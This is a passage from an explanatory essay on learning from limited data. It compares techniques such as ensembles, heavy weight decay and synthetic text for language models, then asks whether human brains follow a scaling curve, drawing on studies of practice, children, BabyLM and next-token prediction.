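The exponent for parameters is about three times Chinchilla's, but the loss falls towards a high limit set by the small dataset. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss is already within 0.04 nats of that limit.

Training several networks and averaging their predictions worked better than enlarging a single network. Each network in such an ensemble starts from different random weights and is trained on the text in a different order, so their errors partly cancel. As more networks were added, the ensemble's loss approached a limit, and the remaining gap shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of networks. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the limit for a single network of any size. In the best ensembles, each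 network was trained for longer and with less weight decay than would be best for a single network.

| Method, 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss (nats) | Data saved compared with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, best size and number of passes | 3.75 | – |
| Heavy weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter networks, unlimited number | 3.27 | – |
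| Ensemble, unlimited number and size | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last three rows are extrapolations. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75.

Increasing size alone helped little once the network was already large for its data. A single well-tuned network with 300 million parameters, trained on 200 million tokens, had a loss of 3.57. According to the fitted curves, an infinitely large network would need about 140 million tokens to reach the same loss.

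The success of ensembles suggests that one trained network doesn't learn all it could from its data. Ordinary training produces one function, while an ensemble is a crude step towards the weighted average that a Bayesian learner uses. The final system need not be large. One 300-million-parameter network, trained on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight networks, kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

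The savings can be larger when a trained model learns a further skill. Starting from an existing model with 3 billion parameters, an ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text scored 40.6 per cent on three tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 per cent. The ensemble used about 18 times less data, but this saving is partly due to the larger run using the original training settings. Smaller batches and repeated passes alone had raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 per cent.

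### A population of networks

Inspired by Solomonoff induction, Mandal and colleagues developed a way to build an ensemble with less compute. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, and saved a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. After the first few cycles, each new copy also learned to imitate the previous one. Finally, they weighted the copies according to how well their combined predictions fitted a small set of unseen text.

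The researchers used 100 million tokens and a network of 1.8 billion parameters. Eight separately trained networks reached a loss of 3.048 after a total of 256 passes over the data. The new method reached 3.003 with the same number of passes and 2.987 with 960. The nanochat reference models needed about 1.29 billion tokens to reach 2.987, so the researchers report that the new method reduces the data needed by a factor of 12.9.

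This is not directly comparable with the factor of 5.17, because the reference models are much weaker. By the same calculation, one ordinary pass with Mandal and colleagues' network already reduces the data needed by a factor of about 2.3, and four passes reduce it by a factor of 4. The method also uses more computation in place of data, since the networks process 96 billion tokens in 960 passes, about 75 times as many as the reference models needed.

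Masking part of the input saves less data. Xu and colleagues trained networks on each passage both as written and with random tokens masked, which makes the exact wording harder to memorise. With 200 to 400 million tokens of training data, adding this to heavy weight decay had the same effect as using about 1.3 times as much data.

### Text generated from the same corpus

A network can also learn from new text generated from existing text. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find pairs of related documents in a corpus and train a model to write one document of each pair from the other. They use this model to generate a large new collection of documents, then train a final model on both the original and the generated text.

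The generated text contains no information from outside the corpus, but it can make connections between documents easier to learn. With a 3-billion-parameter model and up to a trillion training tokens, the method consistently beat repeating the original text. It achieved a significant fraction, but not all, of the improvement that came from 20 times as much unique data.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write 32 new versions of each document in a 200-million-token corpus. Training a 300-million-parameter network on the originals and new versions together lowered its loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, a data saving of 1.48 times. Inserting generated explanations between the parts of each document raised the saving to 1.80 times. However, these figures exclude the text used to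 train Llama. The researchers expect the method to work without an outside model once there is enough data and compute to train a capable generator, but they did not test this.

### Exponent or coefficient

Heavy weight decay and ensembles would become more valuable with scale if they raised the exponent for data, but the best evidence so far suggests that they mainly lower the coefficient. In 2025, Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The data exponents for standard training, heavy weight decay and ensembles were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and the loss floors were between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. With these exponents, a fivefold saving in data corresponds to a coefficient about a third lower.

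This evidence is limited, because each curve has three fitted constants and only four points, and most of the points are extrapolations. The SoftQ fits show how uncertain such exponents are. For an infinitely large network, the formula has a data exponent of 0.125 and a floor of 0.31 nats when fitted to Xu and colleagues' own runs, but an exponent of 0.37 and a floor of 2.44 nats when fitted to Kim and colleagues' runs. A wider range of data would help, but *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), which compares training methods on 10 to 100 million tokens, covers only a factor of 10. Mandal and colleagues used one amount of data, so their results can't show whether the exponent changed.

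A lower coefficient could, in principle, let a network learn from as little data as a person. With a data exponent of 0.235, dividing the coefficient by 5 would reduce the data needed by a factor of 1,000, and dividing it by 26 would reduce it by a factor of a million. The best ensembles divided the coefficient by about 1.5.

### Gwern's proposal

Gwern proposes a much more extreme experiment, which nobody has carried out. The network would have more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, but would train on only about 100 million words, chosen for quality and variety. Training would combine heavy regularisation with a learning rate that repeatedly rises to a very high value and falls again.

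The idea is that ordinary training quickly finds a solution based on memorised facts and shortcuts, and then tends to stay there. Large changes to the weights would throw the network out of such solutions, which Gwern calls catapulting. A very large network would have more paths to a solution based on general rules. The main precedent is that small networks trained on arithmetic, such as addition modulo 113, improve after a delay.

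Training a network with 100 trillion parameters on 100 million words, or about 140 million tokens, would take 8.4 × 10²² operations per pass. Seven passes would take about as much compute as training Chinchilla, so the number of operations need not rule out the experiment. But the weights alone would fill 200 terabytes at 16 bits each, and Gwern expects training to need many sequential steps.

Gwern suggests starting with small networks and arithmetic. Researchers would measure the loss only on the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems and check whether the new training method gives a larger exponent on those problems. A failure would be hard to interpret because he expects such networks to perform badly until late in training, so someone could always argue that the run had stopped too soon.

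Mandal and colleagues' experiment shares some of these features, including cycles, heavy weight decay and a small dataset, but its results show little sign of catapulting. The individual networks got worse after very many cycles, and much of the benefit came from combining them. But each network was more than 5,000 times smaller than the smallest one Gwern has in mind, so the experiment is only weak evidence against the proposal.

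## Whether brains have a scaling curve

As with networks, a scaling curve for brains would require brains that use the same learning rule, differ in size or experience, and take the same test. A single adult gives only one point, which is not enough to determine a slope. Since nobody can raise children on controlled amounts of experience, researchers have to use existing differences, such as practice, age and species.

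A more modest comparison needs only one measurement of each learner. If a person and a network start with similar knowledge and get the same data for the same task, we can compare how many errors they make without knowing either one's scaling exponent.

### Practice within one person

Practice comes closest to the ideal conditions, because the brain stays the same size while its experience grows. In 1981 the psychologists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described "a ubiquitous quantitative law of practice" (quoted in *Seer*, 2026). As people repeat a task, the time they take to do it falls roughly along a straight line on logarithmic axes. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reports that Newell and Rosenbloom averaged the participants' times in each of 15 experiments, and that a power law fitted all 15 averages better than an exponential did.

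Under an exponential law, every trial removes the same fraction of the remaining room for improvement, whereas under a power law that fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of trials so far. Averaging exponential curves with different rates can produce a power law. The table compares one learner, who improves exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per trial, with the average of many exponential learners whose rates also average 0.1 but vary widely, following an exponential distribution.

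| Trials | Room for improvement left, one learner | Room for improvement left, average of many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | Practically 0 | 0.01 |

The average across people follows 1/(1 + 0.1N), which soon approaches a power law with an exponent of 1, although no individual learns that way. Everyone contributes to the early gains, but later only the slow learners are still improving. If people's learning rates follow a gamma distribution, the exponent equals the distribution's shape parameter, so it measures how much people differ rather than how any one of them learns.

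In 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted curves separately for each person and condition in 17 data sets, and an exponential did better than a power law in most cases. Evans and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments, along with a later one, using methods that account for how flexible each formula is. An exponential with a slow start was the best formula in a clear majority of the tasks.

Individual learning curves can be less smooth. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 curves from four cognitive tasks, each with 500 measurements. Several power laws joined end to end fitted the curves significantly better than a single one. Performance usually dipped at a join and then rose above its earlier level, as it would if people were switching to a better strategy. The learning rule may therefore change even within one person.

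Dropout also distorts averages. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* reports that pupils' accuracy on a given musical pitch rose from 65.6 per cent on the first attempt to 70.4 per cent on the fifth and 72.7 per cent on the thirtieth. But only 11.8 per cent of the practice records reached thirty attempts, so part of the late gain may come from weaker pupils giving up.

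Even a reliable exponent for practice would not be comparable with a Chinchilla exponent. Most of these experiments measured response times, and the participants were learning a small extra skill after years of other experience. The closest equivalent for a network is further training of an already trained model.

Similar curve shapes are also weak evidence that two learners work alike. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, shows that the same power law can come from differences between learners, from some situations being much rarer than others, or from a network learning some directions in its data faster than others. Novikov concludes that a learning curve mainly reflects the learner's environment and does not reveal the learner's internal structure.

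### Children of different ages

Children of different ages differ in experience far more than an adult's experience changes during an experiment. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022), Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Participants saw each photograph for 0.3 seconds, then pointed to one of 16 categories, such as bear, car or clock. In the main experiments, many photographs had random black and white specks or a blur-like distortion.

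Accuracy rose with age, most between the 4 to 6 and 7 to 9 age groups. But distortion reduced accuracy by about the same proportion in the youngest children as in adults. Much of the remaining difference came from particular categories. The youngest group recognised cars and aeroplanes nearly as well as adults, but only 36 per cent of undistorted clocks, compared with 97 per cent for adults.

To compare children with networks, Huber and colleagues estimated how many images a child has seen. Their highest estimate counts every fixation (a brief pause of the eyes), at about 2.5 to 3.5 per second. Their lowest counts one new image per minute. The highest estimate is more than 150 times the lowest.

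One network was about as accurate on the distorted photographs as the 13- to 15-year-olds, at roughly 65 per cent. It had processed 7.2 billion images, counting repeats. By the highest estimate of the children's visual input, about 779 million fixations, the network needed about nine times as many images as the children. By the lowest estimate, it needed more than a thousand times as many.

The result is less clear for a network trained on 14 million different photographs, which did about as well as a six- or seven-year-old. A child who saw one image every eight waking seconds would have seen about that many by age seven. The two therefore learned from similar numbers of images if each photograph is counted once. But the network saw its photographs repeatedly, and if the repeats are counted, the child learned from far fewer images.

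These data support the claim that children need fewer images than the tested networks to cope with distortion, at least under most ways of counting, but they do not give a scaling exponent for vision. Between the ages of 4 and 15, children's brains also mature, their attention improves and they go to school, and each age group consisted of different children. Resistance to distortion changed little after the age of nine. The children may have reached their limit by then, in which case the results from later ages can't be used to estimate how quickly they approached it.

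### Contests on unfamiliar objects

Brains and neural networks can be given exactly the same training data if the task uses new objects. Lee and DiCarlo created 64 pairs of unfamiliar three-dimensional objects for *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* (2023). People completed 100 trials for each pair without seeing the same image twice. In each trial, they saw one object for about 0.2 seconds, pressed one of two keys to identify it and learned whether they were right. The experiments produced 371,000 trials.

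People's accuracy was 50 per cent on the first trial, when they could only guess. It rose to 65 per cent on the second trial and 87 per cent by the hundredth.

Lee and DiCarlo gave the same task to 2,408 models. Each model took its description of an image from one layer of a fixed network already trained on ImageNet photographs, and learned only a final layer, using one of seven simple rules. Every model did worse than people over the first five trials, but many did as well or better over the last five.

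Comparing slopes would be misleading here. A model that starts behind people and finishes level with them has a steeper curve because it improved more between those two stages, even though it needed more examples early on. The size of the human advantage depends on where on the curve one measures it.

The choice of fixed network accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variation in how closely the models resembled people, and the learning rule for less than 0.1 per cent. A learner's prior knowledge can therefore matter much more than how it updates. The adults also had decades of visual experience, so the study compared two kinds of trained system learning a further skill. Both had the same task and new data, but their starting points were only roughly matched.

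Some people did better than the average human curve, so it is not a limit on what a brain can do. Of the 22 who completed all 64 tasks, five did significantly better than the best model, averaging 92 per cent accuracy to the model's 88 per cent.

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) later compared people and networks over equal numbers of trials. The networks received feedback after every trial, as people did, and their learning curves were very similar to people's. However, the researchers had chosen the network settings that best reproduced people's average accuracy, so the match shows that some network can learn at a human pace on this task, but not that networks generally do. The more informative result is that people and networks both tended to learn the dominant pattern before the finer distinctions.

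A fair comparison between children and neural networks also has to give both a similar share of labelled examples. Children rarely hear a name for every new object they see, so *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026) compares them with networks that learn from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples.

### People as next-token predictors

People can also guess the next token in a text, so their error can be measured on the same task as a network's. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, had 60 people guess each token in passages of web text before seeing it. They were right 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3 was right 56 per cent on the same text, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant.

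Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 per cent. Counting only whole-word tokens narrowed the gap considerably, so unfamiliar word fragments may explain part of it.

Measuring a person's cross-entropy loss is harder, because nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues instead asked 54 people to compare two tokens at a time. We can calculate the correct token's probability from how likely each alternative seems relative to it. Suppose there are only two alternatives, and they seem half and a quarter as likely as the correct token. The correct token's probability is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 0.57, and the loss is 0.56 nats.

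Comparing every possible alternative would take too long, so the researchers used GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, to generate about ten for each passage. They corrected for how often the model would generate each one. The estimated human loss was higher than GPT-2 small's.

The exact human loss is uncertain because participants could choose from only 11 levels of confidence, some found the scoring confusing, and people are often poor at judging probabilities. The method also assumes that everyone has the same expectations about a given passage. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that the human loss is high but don't give a precise value.

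An often-cited earlier comparison gave people a perplexity of 12 and GPT-3 a perplexity of 20.5. (Perplexity is another way to express the loss, and lower is better.) Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a study in which people rated how human various sentences seemed. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings and losses of older language models, then extended it far beyond those models to estimate a loss for people. The two perplexities also came from different texts.

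Judged by loss alone, an adult would rank below a small model from 2019, although people write much more coherently than that model. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a low loss requires the right probabilities for all of them. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may do better because they can store more general knowledge than people. The experiment used the same task and test text for people and models but did not match their training, so it shows which predict web text better today but very little about which would learn more from the same number of words.

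### Networks with a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, instead limits entrants' language models to 10 million or 100 million words of training text. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the challenge's first three rounds and related work.

A common test in the challenge is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which the two sentences differ in one point of grammar. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The best model in the review, GPT-BERT, scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90 per cent, and the combined judgements of 20 adults score 96 per cent. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children process syntax much like adults by age five,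 after hearing about 50 million words.

A human-to-network ratio based on these scores would be fragile, as a rough calculation shows. Between 10 million and 100 million words, GPT-BERT's error falls from 19 to 14 per cent, which gives an exponent of 0.13 if the floor is zero. If the same line continued, the model would reach 90 per cent accuracy after about 1.3 billion words, 25 times as many as a five-year-old has heard, and 96 per cent after about 1.3 trillion, 25,000 times as many. The choice between these two reasonable human scores changes the ratio a thousandfold, and fitting a line through only two points adds further uncertainty.

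Neural networks also have no single curve to compare with a child's. GPT-2 scored only 75 per cent after training on 100 million words, less than GPT-BERT scored after 10 million. On a harder test of the rare constructions that linguists discuss most, GPT-2 scored 65 per cent after 10 million words and did little better than chance at forming questions.

The word limit leaves other differences in place. Most of the models process their text between 3 and 10 times, so a model limited to 100 million words may process a billion. The third and fourth rounds cap the number of passes at ten, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the main tracks set no limit on compute. The texts also vary, and only about 10 per cent of the training data for the second round's winner was speech addressed to children.

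That last difference seems to affect networks surprisingly little. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Across the studies in the review, child-directed speech had no consistent effect. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that networks and children learn syntax by different computations. Alternatively, BLiMP may not test what children gain from such speech.

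*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), entrants must also save copies of their models at successive stages of training. Testing those copies shows how each skill develops, and researchers could compare the order and timing with how the same skills develop in children who have heard similar numbers of words.

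*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) describes a network trained on video and speech recorded by a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to connect words with objects and could then recognise new examples. Training the same network on different numbers of hours of these recordings would give a slope for the network, but the child's own slope would still be unknown.

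### Brains of different species

Animal brains vary in size by many orders of magnitude, so they might seem to provide the missing slope. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, argued in 2022 that a brain's or network's capability depends mainly on its total training compute. He calculates a brain's training compute by multiplying its operations per second by the length of its learning period, which he takes to be about 30 years for people.

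| System | Estimated operations during learning |
|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

Cannell finds that this order roughly matches an intuitive ranking by intelligence. But a ranking doesn't show how much a tenfold increase in compute improves an animal's performance, and honey bees, cats and people have never taken the same test with the same error measure. Species also differ in their senses, bodies and inborn behaviour. Larger brains generally go with longer lives, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of experience.

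The human total depends heavily on how one counts operations. Cannell's estimate corresponds to about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses that each operate up to 100 times a second for 10⁹ seconds. Counting only the signals that neurons send, at about one a second, gives 2 × 10²³ operations. A person does about 30 times as much computation while learning as GPT-3 did in training by the first count, but less than GPT-3 by the second.

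Cannell restricts the claim to flexible systems that learn efficiently. The claim needs this condition because his own list includes the computers that ran the cryptocurrency Ethereum until 2022, which performed about 5 × 10²⁸ operations and learned nothing. Two species with equal compute could also differ in how efficiently they learn.

Comparing species by neuron count also produces awkward cases. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, although most are in the cerebellum and have few connections. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human number. Cannell suggests that these whales achieve less because they mature sooner and live in an environment with less to learn and few uses for tools. This is plausible, but his formula doesn't include the quality of the environment. If the environment can outweigh a large difference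 in brain size, a curve across species would mix the effects of size and experience.

### Whether the brain is too large for its data

In one forum discussion, a participant argued that the Chinchilla results imply that the human brain is too large for the data it receives in one lifetime, so a bigger brain would gain little. Another participant doubted that a formula fitted to language models could apply to brains. Even if it did, they wrote, the argument would need to establish how many parameters a neuron or synapse is worth and how many data points a year of life contains.

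The answer depends on these factors. Suppose the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each counting as one parameter, and needs Chinchilla's ratio of 20 data points per parameter. It would then need 2 × 10¹⁵ data points. The table shows how many a 30-year-old would have, assuming 16 waking hours a day.

| What counts as a data point | Data points by age 30 | Fraction of the number needed |
|---|---|---|
| A word heard or read, at 2,000 an hour | 3.5 × 10⁸ | 0.0000002 |
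| A fixation, at 3 a second | 2 × 10⁹ | 0.000001 |
| 10 bits from the eye, at 10⁷ bits per second | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.3 |
| 10 bits from the eye, at 10⁸ bits per second | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 3 |

The brain is millions of times too large for its data in the first row and too small in the last. If a synapse were equivalent to a thousand parameters, the brain would be too large in every row.

Even in the first row, "too large" would mean only that the brain is above the compute-optimal size. Under the Chinchilla formula, a larger brain with the same experience would still do better. Evolution also faces different trade-offs. Doubling an animal's experience may require a much longer childhood, with a greater risk of dying before it reproduces, while doubling its brain mainly requires more food. If the longer childhood reduces reproduction more than the need for extra food does, natural selection should favour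 a brain larger than the compute-optimal size.

Cannell drew another lesson from Chinchilla in a comment on Nardo's *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (2022). He wrote that current language models need far too much data, and that human brains prove a system can learn more from orders of magnitude less. If he is right, brains follow a different scaling curve, and we can infer little about the best size for a brain from the best ratio of parameters to data for a transformer.

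The test on unfamiliar objects avoids converting synapses or seconds of vision, because people and models saw the same number of images. People were ahead after five. The brain's position on a network's scaling curve depends on both conversion factors. A scaling exponent for brains would not, but estimating one requires brains that differ only in size or experience, and none of the comparisons so far provides them.
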